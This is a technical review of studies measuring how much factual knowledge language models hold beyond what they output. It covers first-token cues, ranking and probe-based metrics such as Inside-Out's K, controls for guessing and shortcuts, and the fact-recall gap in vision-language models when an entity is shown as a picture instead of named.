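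Supplying a random first token instead of the right one lowered accuracy in every model, by 22.7 points on average. For the two Llama-3.1 models, Sok and colleagues also tried the wrong first token to which the model assigned the highest probability. This lowered accuracy by 7 to 15 points, while the right token raised it by 9 to 23 points on the same questions. A generic opening, "Given the question, my answer is:", changed Llama-3.1 8B's accuracy by less than a point on each question set.

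The generic opening is the most useful of these controls. Like the first token of the answer, it should make a model less likely to decline, but it didn't help. This suggests that the first token's benefit didn't come mainly from the model answering more questions. The random and wrong tokens show that the content of the cue matters, but they aren't evidence against guessing, because a model that guesses from the start of an answer will also do badly when given the wrong start.

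In a multilingual test, the cue helped in all seven languages, but much less in some than in others. This is probably partly because many first tokens are only one character long.

| Language | Llama: one-character first tokens | Llama-3.1 70B: gain in points | Qwen: one-character first tokens | Qwen-2.5 72B: gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 20% | 20.3 | 47% | 18.3 |
| Spanish | 22% | 22.1 | 49% | 17.5 |
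| Japanese | 50% | 19.2 | 71% | 10.0 |
| Korean | 65% | 18.2 | 94% | 8.5 |
| Chinese | 64% | 12.7 | 78% | 11.0 |
| Arabic | 38% | 15.2 | 54% | 5.4 |
| Russian | 56% | 8.9 | 88% | 3.7 |

Russian has the smallest gains for both models, although both answer Russian questions comparatively well without the cue. A single Cyrillic letter fits many names, while a Chinese character or a Korean syllable rules out far more. Cue length also matters within English, where a one-character cue raised Qwen-2.5 72B's exact-match accuracy by 8 points and a cue of four or more characters raised it by 17. Comparing languages is therefore a poor way to judge how much a model has stored in each, unless the cues are equally informative.

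### Guessing from the first letters

Sok and colleagues themselves state the main objection. If a model is told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics starts with "P", it can guess Paris without having stored the fact.

The chain of token probabilities shows how strong this effect can be. For any complete answer $y$ that begins with the token $t_1$,

$$P(y \mid x, t_1) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(t_1 \mid x)}$$

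The cue rules out every answer that starts differently and leaves the relative odds of the rest unchanged. Suppose a model can recall the names of 20 host cities but not the years they hosted, assigns each city the same probability, and can recall only one that starts with "P". Asked who hosted the 1900 games, it gives Paris a probability of 5% without the cue and 100% with it. In the guess correction, $g$ rises from 0.05 to 1 even though the model never learned the answer.

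An error is therefore cue-recoverable if, roughly, the model gives the right answer a higher probability than any other answer that starts with the same token. Greedy decoding can still miss that answer because it chooses one token at a time. Recovery is more impressive when there are many plausible answers with that start. For example, recovering the name of a novelist from "Mar" is more impressive than recovering an Olympic host city from its first token, because many novelists have first names that start with "Mar" and few cities have hosted the Olympics.

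Sok and colleagues tried to measure how much the cue adds beyond the answers a model already gives some probability. For each question, they listed the most probable first tokens, enough to cover 95% of the probability, and had the model complete each one. For the two Llama-3.1 models, the list included the correct first token in about two-fifths of the errors. The cue corrected about half of these errors, in effect by selecting an answer already on the list.

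The errors whose correct first token was missing from the shortlist are harder to interpret. For Llama-3.1 8B, the cue corrected 40.4% of them, while at least one shortlisted token led to a correct answer for only 24.8%, presumably through a different name or wording. The cue therefore produced correct answers that the shortlisted tokens would not have. Sok and colleagues argue that if it did this by giving the answer away, its advantage should be largest for tokens that begin only one answer in the question set. The advantage was 8 points for those tokens, but 15 to 16 points for tokens that begin between 2 and 20 answers.

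This is weak evidence, because answers to other questions don't compete with the correct one. "Pa" begins many answers in a trivia set, including Pablo Picasso and Pakistan, but a model asked for an Olympic host will not output either. Sok and colleagues acknowledge that their count is only a proxy for how many plausible answers a token allows. None of their controls measures the guess rate with the cue in place. Keeping the first token but swapping in an invented entity, as in the Daniel Ceccaldi example, would estimate it.

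### Sampled reasoning without a cue

Sok and colleagues checked whether models could reach the answer by themselves. They had Llama-3.1 8B reason step by step 16 times on each question and counted the question as solved if any of the 16 answers was right (pass@16). The model solved 77% of its cue-recoverable errors this way, compared with 59% of all its errors. The figures for Llama-3.1 70B were 62% and 47%.

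The comparison with all errors understates the difference, because those include the errors that the cue corrected. Of the errors that the cue did not correct, sampled reasoning solved about 44% for the 8B model and 34% for the 70B model, calculated from the counts. The two methods tend to succeed on the same questions.

But guessing would also produce this overlap. A model that gives 20 host cities equal probability would name Paris at least once in 16 tries 56% of the time, and with only five candidates this rises to 97%. Questions with few plausible answers are therefore easy to pass with 16 tries and easy to guess from a first token. Sok and colleagues describe pass@16 as the criterion Calderon and colleagues use for an encoded fact, but Calderon and colleagues' criterion depends on the source passage and requires most responses to be right. Counting how often most of the 16 answers were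 right would have been a stricter check on the same samples.

The errors that reasoning never corrected are the closest equivalent here to James and Burke's "don't know" responses. The cue still corrected 27% of them for the 8B model and 34% for the 70B model, whereas James and Burke's related words had no effect on people who gave "don't know" responses. This is probably partly because the 16 samples missed stored facts and partly because the model guessed answers from the first token.

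One can roughly correct for guessing by assuming that every correction on an error reasoning didn't solve was a guess, and that guessing is equally easy on the errors it did solve. Llama-3.1 8B's guess rate is then 27%. The cue corrected 60% of the errors that reasoning solved, and adjusting for guesses lowers this to 45%, or about 27% of all the model's errors instead of the headline 46%. For the 70B model, the same calculation gives 19% instead of 47%. These estimates are too low if some unsolved errors involve stored facts, and too high if questions solved by reasoning are easier to guess. Still, they suggest that guessing could account for much of the headline figures.

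### The crossed-cue control

The crossed-cue control tests the guessing objection more directly. It compares the right start with a wrong start that should be equally useful to a model that is only guessing. Suppose one question asks for the host city of the 1900 Olympics (Paris) and another for the host city of the 1908 Olympics (London). The model gets each question twice, once with "P" and once with "L". If it holds the answers, it should respond differently to the right start than to the wrong one.

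Sok and colleagues used only questions whose correct first token was missing from the model's shortlist, because guessing is the biggest concern for those questions. A language model sorted the expected answers into seven types, such as person, location and date. The researchers then paired questions from the same set and of the same type, provided that neither question's first token could begin a correct answer to the other. They also matched the two tokens by prior probability, which is the probability the model gave each as a first token before seeing any cue. In the main results, the two probabilities differ by at most a factor of about 2.7.

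Each token is the right cue for one question in the pair and the wrong cue for the other, so any effect it has on confidence regardless of the question cancels out. Confidence here means low average entropy over the continuation. For example, models continue "Leon" with "ardo" with high confidence whatever the question, but this raises confidence both when "Leon" is the right cue and when it is the wrong one.

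| Model | Questions | Answer changed by right start | Answer changed by wrong start | More confident after right start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 2,332 | 74% | 78% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 1,485 | 60% | 63% | 65.0% |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 2,845 | 83% | 89% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1,760 | 80% | 83% | 60.0% |

Supplying the correct first token changed the answer about as often as supplying a wrong one, and largely on the same questions. A changed answer is therefore a sign that the model was unsure, and isn't evidence that the token prompted the model to recall a stored fact. The model almost never answered correctly after a wrong first token, but this is little evidence that it lacked the fact, because its answer already began with the wrong token.

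That leaves confidence. Random guessing would favour the right start half the time, and all four models clearly did better. The effect is still modest on average. A model that recognised the right start on a third of the questions and guessed on the rest would score 66.7%, and recognising it on a fifth would give Gemma's 60.0%.

The model's confidence favours the right start much more often on questions where that start leads to a correct answer. When Sok and colleagues always kept the more confident of the two continuations, Llama-3.1 8B's exact-match accuracy was 25.3%, compared with 30.1% when it always got the right start. Since the wrong start almost never gave a correct answer, confidence must have favoured the right start in about 84% of the cases where that start led to a correct answer, and in only about 59% of the others. Across the four models, these shares are 75–84% and 52–59%.

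This is fairly good evidence that models hold some information about answers whose first token they had given very little probability, but it doesn't show that they hold the whole fact. A model that holds only the information that a painter was Norwegian may continue the start of a Norwegian name with higher probability than the start of a French one, even though both belong to the type "person". Matching the starts by prior probability should remove part of this effect, but the model may still fit one start to the painter's nationality more easily than the other.

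Sok and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-3.1 8B with narrower types, such as cities and countries instead of locations. They scored whole pairs this time, and the share that favoured the right cues fell only from 72.2% to 68.8%. The narrower types still don't separate people by nationality or period, so partial knowledge could still explain some of the preference.

### Finding the right start unaided

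A model might be able to correct itself by trying several first tokens, if it could recognise the right one. Sok and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1 8B. For each of the 26 letters and 10 digits, they took the most probable token that began with that character and let the model complete the answer, which gave 36 candidates per question. They then used the model's own probabilities to choose one. These results include one-token answers and count only exact matches as correct.

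| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary greedy answer | 50.0% |
| Majority vote over 16 sampled answers | 51.6% |
| Most probable of the 36 candidates | 52.2% |
| Beam search, which keeps eight partial answers in play | 53.0% |
| Any of the 36 candidates is right | 64.2% |
| Right first token supplied | 64.9% |

The 36 candidates included a correct answer almost as often as the first-token cue produced one, but choosing among them by the model's probabilities raised accuracy only about two points above that of the ordinary answer. Scoring only the continuation, without the first token's probability, lowered accuracy to 45.7%. It corrected more of the answers that had started wrongly but replaced too many that had been right.

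When the model's own first character was wrong, the right character led to a more confident continuation than the median of the other 35 characters on 82.7% of questions, but it led to a more confident continuation than the model's own choice on only 39.9%. The crossed-cue control leaves out the model's own choice, because it compares the right start with a wrong one that the model had also given little probability. For example, if the answer is Paris, the model is often more confident in Paris than in a city it had given little probability, but it is usually still more confident in the wrong city it first chose.

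## Looking for the fact in answer rankings and internal states

Sok and colleagues tried 36 different starts to look beyond the model's first answer. Other researchers have looked for the fact further down the model's ranking of possible answers, or in the numbers the model computes before it writes anything. These methods don't need a cue, but a right answer can appear in either place even if the model hasn't stored the fact.

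### Right answers further down the ranking

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, introduced Hits@k, the share of questions for which the right answer is among the $k$ tokens the model ranks highest. On questions from DBpedia, a database of facts drawn from Wikipedia, Llama-3-8B ranked the right answer first for 17.2% of questions and in the top five for 57.9%. They conclude that the model stores far more than it outputs. In their example, a model names Seattle as the capital of Washington state but also gives Olympia, the correct answer, a high probability.

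That example also shows why a top-five hit is weak evidence. A model that has narrowed the answer to five cities in Washington, including Olympia, will always have Olympia in its top five, even if it has not stored which one is the capital. If $m$ answers are equally plausible to the model, the right one is in the top $k$ with probability $k/m$ (or 1 if $m$ is smaller than $k$). With 20 plausible answers, a top-five hit happens by chance 25% of the time, and with 1,000, only 0.5% of the time. As with first-token cues, a hit is stronger evidence when there are many plausible answers, and a prompt-only baseline would help estimate the chance rate.

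The matching rule makes hits even easier. Tao and colleagues count a token as a match if it shares three consecutive characters with the right answer, so "San" counts for San Francisco even if the model was about to write San Diego. This may explain an odd result on questions about books. With $k$ set to 100, Llama-3-8B scored 67.8% on the most popular books and Llama-3-70B only 44.2%. Tao and colleagues take such results as a sign that larger models don't necessarily remember more, but the scores seem more likely to reflect something other than memory.

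The headline figure of 57.9% can't be an average of the top-five scores in the paper's appendix, which are 48.3%, 42.4% and 36.9% for popular, middling and rare DBpedia entities. The headline figure of 17.2% is not the model's accuracy, which was between 5.1% and 9.8% for the three groups.

The same paper includes a more informative test of whether models can produce correct answers that they don't give by default. The prompt told models to answer "unsure" if they didn't know, and more than half of Llama-3-8B's DBpedia responses were "unsure", blank or otherwise uninformative. Tao and colleagues discarded uninformative first tokens, took the most probable remaining one and had the model continue from it. This first-token cue comes from the model's own predictions, so it can't leak the answer. Accuracy on popular entities rose from 9.8% to 13.6% for Llama-3-8B and from 11.2% to 23.0% for Llama-3-70B.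 So some "unsure" responses had hidden a right answer, though far fewer than the top-five scores suggest. The paper doesn't report how many wrong answers the procedure added.

### Knowledge as correctly ordered pairs

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, replace the top-$k$ cut-off with a comparison between answers. They collect many candidate answers to a question, sort them into correct and incorrect, and give each a score using information from the model. Knowledge is then the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score. If $A$ is the set of correct candidates, $W$ the set of wrong ones and $S$ the scoring method,

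$$K_q(S) = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{w \in W} \mathbb{1}\left[S(q,a) > S(q,w)\right]$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if not. The score for a fact, $K$, averages this over different phrasings of the question. A stricter measure, $K^*$, is 1 if every pair is in the right order and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model gets the question about Oasis's first gig, and two methods score five candidates. The scores are invented.

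| Candidate | Correct? | Score by method 1 | Score by method 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Haçienda | No | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Boardwalk | Yes | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| The Leadmill | No | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| The Boardwalk club | Yes | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| King Tut's | No | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Two correct and three wrong answers make six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Under method 1, "Boardwalk" scores higher than two of the wrong answers and "The Boardwalk club" scores higher than one, so $K$ is 3/6, or 0.5. Under method 2, both correct answers score higher than all three wrong ones, so $K$ and $K^*$ are both 1. $K$ avoids the main weakness of Hits@k because random scores would give a $K$ of about 0.5 however many candidates there are.

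Under this definition, a model has knowledge only relative to a scoring method, and Gekhman and colleagues use two kinds. External scores depend only on the probabilities the model gives to tokens, which anyone can read if the developer makes them available. One is the probability of writing the answer, and another is that probability adjusted for length. A third, P(True), measures how strongly the model favours the response "correct" when shown the question with a proposed answer.

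An internal score can also use the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe, a simple linear classifier, that takes the hidden state after a question and answer and predicts whether the answer is correct. They define a model as having hidden knowledge if its average $K$ is higher for an internal score than for any external one.

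The probe and P(True) both receive the candidate answer as part of their input, so they measure recognition. The probability of writing an answer is closer to recall.

### The 40% gap

The study tests three open models, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, on about 1,700 questions each. The questions ask for a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a musician's record label or a book's author. Gekhman and colleagues chose these relations because they have one clear answer and are hard to guess. For each question, they took the model's greedy answer and sampled 1,000 more. They added the reference answer for the 64% of questions where the model had not produced it. A model from another family then judged whether each candidate answer was correct.

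The probe had the highest average $K$ for all three models on all four relations. Its $K$ was on average 40% higher than that of the best external score, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. These gaps are relative, so a $K$ of 0.70 is 40% higher than one of 0.50. P(True) was always the best external score, so the models were better at confirming right answers than at writing them.

A large gap in $K$ had little effect on accuracy. The table shows the share of questions with a correct final answer, averaged over the three models.

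| How the final answer was chosen | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 21.2% |
| Most common of the 1,000 samples | 22.0% |
| Most probable sample | 22.3% |
| Sample with the highest probe score | 23.7% |
| Highest probe score, with the reference answer added | 32.0% |
| Any sample is correct | 44.3% |

Gemma had by far the largest gap in $K$, but choosing by probe score raised its accuracy by only one point, compared with three for Llama. The final answer depends only on which candidate ranks first, while $K$ also rises when a method ranks the right answer above candidates near the bottom of the list.

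### Answers that 1,000 samples never produced

For 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. When Gekhman and colleagues added the reference answer to the candidates, the probe scored it above every wrong one for some of these questions, which made up 9% of the total. The share was 7.2% under stricter conditions, which also required the model to give the reference answer a probability below 1%. Gekhman and colleagues describe these as facts that the model knows perfectly but practically never generates.

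Chance can't easily explain the 9%, which is about a sixth of the questions with no correct sample. Random scores would rank the reference answer first only about 5% of the time, even with only 20 distinct wrong candidates. But the reference answer is the only candidate in these questions that the model didn't write. For an obscure novel, the model's own candidates may include invented names and famous authors who are obviously wrong, so a probe that merely favours the names of real, minor authors could pick out the right one. Adding the correct answers to other questions as decoys would test whether the probe is doing this.

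The paper's worked example has a related problem. When asked who makes the Volvo B58, a bus, Gemma gave BMW a probability of 0.761, probably because BMW makes an engine called the B58. "Volvo" got 0.012, and the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", never appeared in the samples. The probe scored both correct answers above all four wrong ones, but their scores were 0.465 and 0.080. At the usual cut-off of 0.5, it would have classed both as wrong, but $K$ depends only on the order of the scores.

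Gekhman and colleagues dropped questions that contain the full reference answer, but they kept this one because it contains only part of it, "Volvo". The Apple Watch case is nearly the same. A probe trained on 500 manufacturer questions could have learned to favour answers that share a word with the product's name, without detecting any stored fact about buses.

### What else a probe could learn

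A probe is trained on labelled answers, so it can learn regularities in them, as OptiPrompt did with its training facts. Gekhman and colleagues removed overlaps between the training and test questions, such as a person who appears as a subject in one set and as someone's spouse in the other. This prevents the probe from memorising test facts, but it can still learn general patterns like the one about product names.

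The probe's correct training examples were greedy answers, and its wrong ones were sampled with extra randomness, so it could also have learned to recognise answers to which the model assigns a high probability. It can't have learned only that, because it often ranked right answers above wrong ones to which the model assigned a far higher probability.

Many other probes predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, and they can succeed by detecting hard questions. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives the example of a model that is weak on history but has learned about Abraham Lincoln. A probe that has only learned to spot history questions will wrongly predict that the model can't answer one about Lincoln. The pairs in $K$ avoid most of this problem because both answers in a pair belong to the same question.

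In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict one model's errors from another model's hidden states, to test whether probes were picking up question difficulty. If another model's hidden states predict Llama's errors as well as Llama's own do, the probe isn't detecting anything specific to Llama's memory. On full test sets, the other model's states did about as well for most of the models tested. But in factual tests, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of questions, so one model's success was a good predictor of another's. On factual questions where the two models differed, probes on the model's own states did better by about 5%, while in mathematics they had no advantage. This is fairly good evidence that factual probes detect something particular to the model, but most of their success in ordinary tests doesn't depend on it.

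A simpler control is a classifier that uses only the visible text. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports that word frequencies and the lengths of the question and answer didn't account for its probe results. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found the opposite when models had to write the conclusions of logical arguments. For a 4-billion-parameter model, ten visible features, such as length and completeness, reached an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for hidden states. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct item scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. These models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot. Short names leave fewer visible signs of error, so the result may not carry over to Gekhman and colleagues' questions.

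### Plausible answers and unfamiliar wording

Even a probe of the model's internal states may detect plausibility rather than truth. The risk is greatest when experimenters write the wrong answers. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) notes that earlier studies relied mainly on artificial or altered statements rather than claims that models had made. For this reason, Gekhman and colleagues used the model's own errors, which should be about as plausible to the model as wrong answers can be.

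Another control removes the information needed to judge the answer. Villuri and colleagues also gave models logical premises with a proposed conclusion, half of them valid and half made invalid by a single change. A probe on a 0.6-billion-parameter model separated the two with an AUC of 0.962. With the premises deleted it still reached 0.817, so much of the signal came from the conclusion alone. But when the wrong conclusions used the same words with the roles swapped, deleting the premises lowered the AUC from 0.915 to 0.592, so in that case the probe depended mostly on the full argument. The equivalent for factual recall would be to score "the Boardwalk" as the answer to the same question about a different band. The score should fall if the probe detects the fact, but not if it only measures how likely the Boardwalk is as a venue.

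Gekhman and colleagues' definition averages over phrasings, but they tested only one per question to save computing time. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, suggest that wording matters. They tested ten models on true and false statements before and after adding typos, changing the word order or translating them. For Llama 3.1 8B, probes separated simple true and false statements with an AUC of at least 0.96. Separation got worse as the wording became less like ordinary text, even when they retrained the probes on the altered statements, so the problem was in the model's internal states and not just in probes that failed to transfer. Typos and scrambled word order are harsher than ordinary paraphrases, so a second natural phrasing might change $K$ much less.

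### How much the output already shows

The harshest criticism of hidden knowledge is that most of it is visible in how strongly the model prefers one answer to another. In Villuri and colleagues' test, the 0.6-billion-parameter model answered YES to all 1,200 conclusions, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. But it preferred YES to NO more strongly for valid conclusions, and the strength of this preference alone gave an AUC of 0.887, against 0.964 for the probe. Requiring a stronger preference before counting an answer as YES raised accuracy to 81%. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the probe's advantage in AUC shrank to 0.008.

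Villuri and colleagues apply this conclusion to earlier work on hidden knowledge, including Gekhman and colleagues' results. I don't think their threshold argument explains the 40% gap. $K$ depends on the order of scores within a question, so a constant bias towards "correct" would not change it, and P(True) already uses the model's output probabilities. Villuri and colleagues also test logic and maze problems, which give the premises in the prompt, rather than facts the model has to recall.

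They also found that the preference sometimes reversed when models had to answer with arbitrary letters instead of YES and NO. For one 4-billion-parameter model, the AUC fell to 0.03, meaning it almost always preferred the wrong letter. Gekhman and colleagues' P(True) also uses letters, with "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect. P(True) can't have reversed in general, since it was their best external score, but a milder form of the problem would make the gap look larger than it is.

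The comparison also favours the probe because Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 labelled questions about the same four relations, while P(True) had no worked examples. Their definition requires the internal score to beat every possible external one, but they tested only three, which is too few to show this. A fairer test would give P(True) some examples, try several wordings and train a classifier on the output probabilities.

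No independent group appears to have repeated the 40% comparison with these changes, or with larger models. *LUMOS* (2026) uses a similar probe, trained on one correct and one wrong answer per question, to measure how much knowledge a model retains, but it does not replicate the comparison. It reports the average probe score for correct answers only, so a probe that rated every answer highly would also do well.

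### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe can find information that plays no part in producing the answer. Researchers test for this by changing the hidden states and checking whether the output changes. A linear probe's score rises fastest along one direction in the space of hidden states. Researchers can remove that direction from the hidden states or push the states along it (steering).

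*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested the effect of removing directions from Minerva-7B's internal states on 25 prompts where the model gave a falsehood instead of the right token. A probe told true premises from false ones with 77% accuracy, but removing the probe's direction restored the right token in none of the 25 cases. Removing the direction associated with the false token restored the right token in 11. The right token was therefore recoverable in many cases, but the information the probe used wasn't what caused the model to keep giving the falsehood. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports a similar result for medical questions, where a probe could detect errors that fixed steering did not correct.

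Steering also needs its own control, because any large change to the hidden states might alter an answer. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), steering Qwen2-7B in a random direction lowered its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, by 0.8 points, and steering it at right angles to the learned direction lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. Neither change was statistically significant, so random disturbance would poorly explain a clear improvement along the learned direction.

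A successful push would be better evidence of a stored fact than the probe's score. The same direction is used for every question, so it can't contain the name of the Boardwalk. If the push makes a model name the club, the name must come from the rest of the model, either as a recalled fact or a lucky guess. A failed push shows much less, because the model may have stored the fact in a form that this direction doesn't affect.

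### Hidden from the output or missing the right context

Calderon and colleagues, three of whom also worked on *Inside-Out*, offer another explanation for hidden knowledge. They suggest that the model may have encoded these facts but recall them only in some contexts, so the right prompt would bring them out. The 1,000 samples don't count against this, because they all came from the same prompt. More samples from that prompt can reveal less probable answers, but not what the model would write after the source passage.

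The two accounts conflict more directly than they seem to. Gekhman and colleagues count any score based on the model's output probabilities as external, which arguably includes a score taken after the source passage. If that score ranked the answers as well as the probe did, the fact would no longer count as hidden under their definition. Haller and colleagues' results also fit the context account, since they suggest that internal signals, too, depend on familiar wording.

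Still, the methods can disagree about a single fact. A model might complete a memorised passage about Oasis but fail to rank the Boardwalk above the other clubs when given only the question and a list of clubs. By Calderon and colleagues' test, it would encode the fact, but its $K$ would be low. Another model might recognise the Boardwalk as correct but never produce it from the passage, which would give the opposite result.

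Running both tests on the same facts would help decide between the accounts, but nobody appears to have done so. The best place to start would be the 7.2% of questions where the probe ranked the reference answer first but the model never produced a correct one. If the models produced most of these answers when prompted with the source passage, the failure would lie mainly in the original prompt. If they produced few, either the models can recognise facts that they can't produce even in a familiar context, or the probe ranked the right answers first for some other reason. The decoys and the question about a different band would help distinguish between these two explanations. The comparison would have to use open models, because a probe needs hidden states, which the developers of GPT-5 and Gemini don't release.

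## Replacing the entity's name with its picture

Every test described so far names the entity in words. Replacing the name "Oasis" with a photograph of the band doesn't change the right answer, so a model that stores a fact about the band once should be able to recall it from either the name or the photograph. Most tested models recall fewer facts from pictures than from names, even when they can identify what is pictured. The loss ranges from nothing to about half of the correct answers, depending on the model and on how the researchers chose the questions.

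### Checking that the model can identify the picture

Researchers call questions with a visual reference two-hop questions, because the model has to recognise the band before it can recall the club.

A simple comparison of scores mixes the two steps. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *VisualSimpleQA*, wrote 500 questions about pictures, each with a text-only version that states what the model needs to see in the picture. They then calculate

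$$\text{relative degradation} = \frac{\text{score with text} - \text{score with picture}}{\text{score with text}}$$

and use it to evaluate the part of the model that processes images. But the drop also includes questions where the model recognised the entity and still couldn't recall the fact.

Studies of recall ask the model to identify each picture, then discard the pictures it misidentifies. This leaves each model with its own set of questions, mostly about entities it knows fairly well, so the scores are a poor way to rank models and provide little information about recall of obscure entities.

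### How the choice of questions widens the gap

The largest reported gap comes from Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?* They tested seven models (three from the LLaVA family, two from InstructBLIP, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) on pictures of everyday objects, dishes, landmarks and handwritten digits. The digit questions were sums, such as "the digit in the image + 17". A language model generated the other questions, many of them from Wikipedia, such as which city the Gateway of India is in.

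They filtered the questions separately for each model. The model had to identify the entity in the picture, answer correctly when given both the picture and the name, and fail when the question left out the name and the picture was uninformative, such as random pixels. This last filter applies the idea of a prompt-only baseline to individual questions. On the remaining questions, the models were right 84.70% of the time with the name and an uninformative picture, and 42.05% with the real picture and no name.

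Both figures cover only questions that the models had already answered correctly with the picture and the name together, so accuracy started at 100% and the figures are not ordinary recall rates. Removing the picture lowered accuracy by 15 points, and removing the name lowered it by 58.

The selection also favours the name. The question used to select items differs from the one in the name condition only in its picture, so a model that got it right by luck would probably do so again. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly from the name and 60 from the picture, with 45 questions in common. If the tester keeps only the 60 that the model got right from the name, the scores become 100% and 75%, although the name and the picture worked equally well. Filtering out guessable questions has the same effect, because it removes questions that the model could have got right in the picture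 condition from the wording alone.

Some questions also lose their meaning when a picture replaces the entity's name. One asks which road reaches the North Slope of Alaska, where the entity is "road" and the answer is the Dalton Highway. With a photograph in place of the word "road", the question is hard to phrase without seeming to ask about the particular road shown.

Accuracy fell most for the digits, from 98.66% with the digit in the text to 31.28% with its picture. The models had identified the pictured digits correctly and could do the sums. Their difficulty with pictures therefore isn't specific to stored facts, and may affect any question that requires a model to identify something and then use it.

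### Smaller gaps with a lighter filter

An earlier study, *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024), selected questions only by whether the model could identify the picture. Its dataset, PopVQA, contains 15,395 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and brand logos, with at least two questions about each entity. LLaVA-1.5-7B identified 925 of the entities. It answered 45.3% of the questions about them correctly when given the name and 27.6% when given the picture, a gap of about 18 points. The gap was 12 points for a 34-billion-parameter LLaVA model and 4 points for Qwen2-VL.

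In *Too Late to Recall* (2025), Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues extended the comparison to 14 models. They generated 15,000 questions about pictures from Wikipedia and tested each model until it had answered 1,000 questions about pictures it could identify. Pixtral-12B failed to identify about 24% of the pictures it was shown.

Most of these models are adapter models. Their developers took a finished language model, the backbone, and trained a connection between it and a separate program that processes images. Native models learn from images and text together from the start. The table shows results for ten of the 14 models, with and without an instruction to reason step by step.

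| Model | Type | Name | Picture | Name, step by step | Picture, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Adapter | 30% | 19% | 35% | 18% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | Adapter | 44% | 28% | 45% | 37% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | Adapter | 41% | 23% | 46% | 28% |
| Pixtral-12B | Adapter | 41% | 36% | 45% | 48% |
| Pixtral-Large-124B | Adapter | 68% | 56% | 72% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Adapter | 30% | 28% | 35% | 43% |
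| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Adapter | 49% | 53% | 52% | 56% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Native | 40% | 40% | 41% | 46% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Native | 46% | 46% | 53% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | Native | 77% | 73% | 79% | 79% |

Without step-by-step reasoning, 11 of the 14 models did worse with pictures than with names. The exceptions were the two Gemma-3 models, which showed no difference, and Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which did better. Small losses, such as Qwen2.5-VL-7B's two points on 1,000 questions, could be due to chance.

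For adapter models, the figures in the "Name" columns come from the original backbone, before any training on images. Part of the gap could therefore come from facts that the model lost during that training. This is unlikely to be the main cause for LLaVA-1.5-7B, because Cohen and colleagues tested the vision-language model itself with both the name and the picture and found a larger gap, 18 points instead of 11.

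Both the largest and the smallest of these comparisons included GPT-4o. Ashok and colleagues report that accuracy consistently fell by over 50% and that the gap remained wide for their strongest models, while Venhoff and colleagues found that GPT-4o lost only four points. The pictures and questions also differed, so selection can't account for all of the difference. Still, the drop from 84.70% to 42.05% is a poor estimate of what a model loses on an ordinary question when a picture replaces the name.

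### Recognition that comes too late

Cohen et al. and Venhoff et al. both attribute the loss to the order in which the model processes information. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each with an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. Studies of text-only models suggest that the MLPs in the early layers retrieve many of the facts about an entity. For example, when the tokens of "Perito Moreno Glacier" pass through them, these MLPs add information related to Argentina.

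The model converts a picture into a series of vectors, which pass through the same stack of layers. In the LLaVA models, these vectors have little in common with the vectors for words. Their average cosine similarity is 0.06 to 0.08, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means the same direction. The layers gradually turn the picture's vectors into a representation of the glacier, but by then the vectors have already passed the early MLPs that would have supplied Argentina.

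Cohen and colleagues tested the timing by replacing the picture's internal states with those from a picture of another entity while LLaVA-1.5-7B was identifying the first. A swap at any layer up to the 14th always made the model name the new entity. The model mostly kept to the original entity only when the swap came at about layer 20 or later, well past the middle of the model. The rest of the prompt must therefore receive the decisive information about identity between those layers. This account fits a common error. When asked for a person's spouse or parent, the models often named the person in the picture, as if they had identified that person but had no layers left to recall the relative.

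Venhoff and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to predict which of 50 kinds of thing a picture showed. In three LLaVA models, the probes did poorly in the early layers and improved sharply between the middle and late ones. The probes did well at every layer in Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, whose recall drops little or not at all when a picture replaces the name. They also estimated which parts of each model were needed for its correct answers. The early layers mattered in all the models when the prompt gave a name, but only in Gemma and Qwen when it gave a picture.

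These comparisons show that late recognition and poor recall occur in the same models. To test whether late recognition causes poor recall, Venhoff and colleagues took 100 questions for each LLaVA model, all of which the model had answered incorrectly from the picture and its backbone had answered correctly from the name. They copied the outputs of the backbone's early MLPs as it processed the name and inserted them into the LLaVA model as it processed the picture. This corrected 35% of the answers on average, while inserting the same outputs at a random position corrected 16%.

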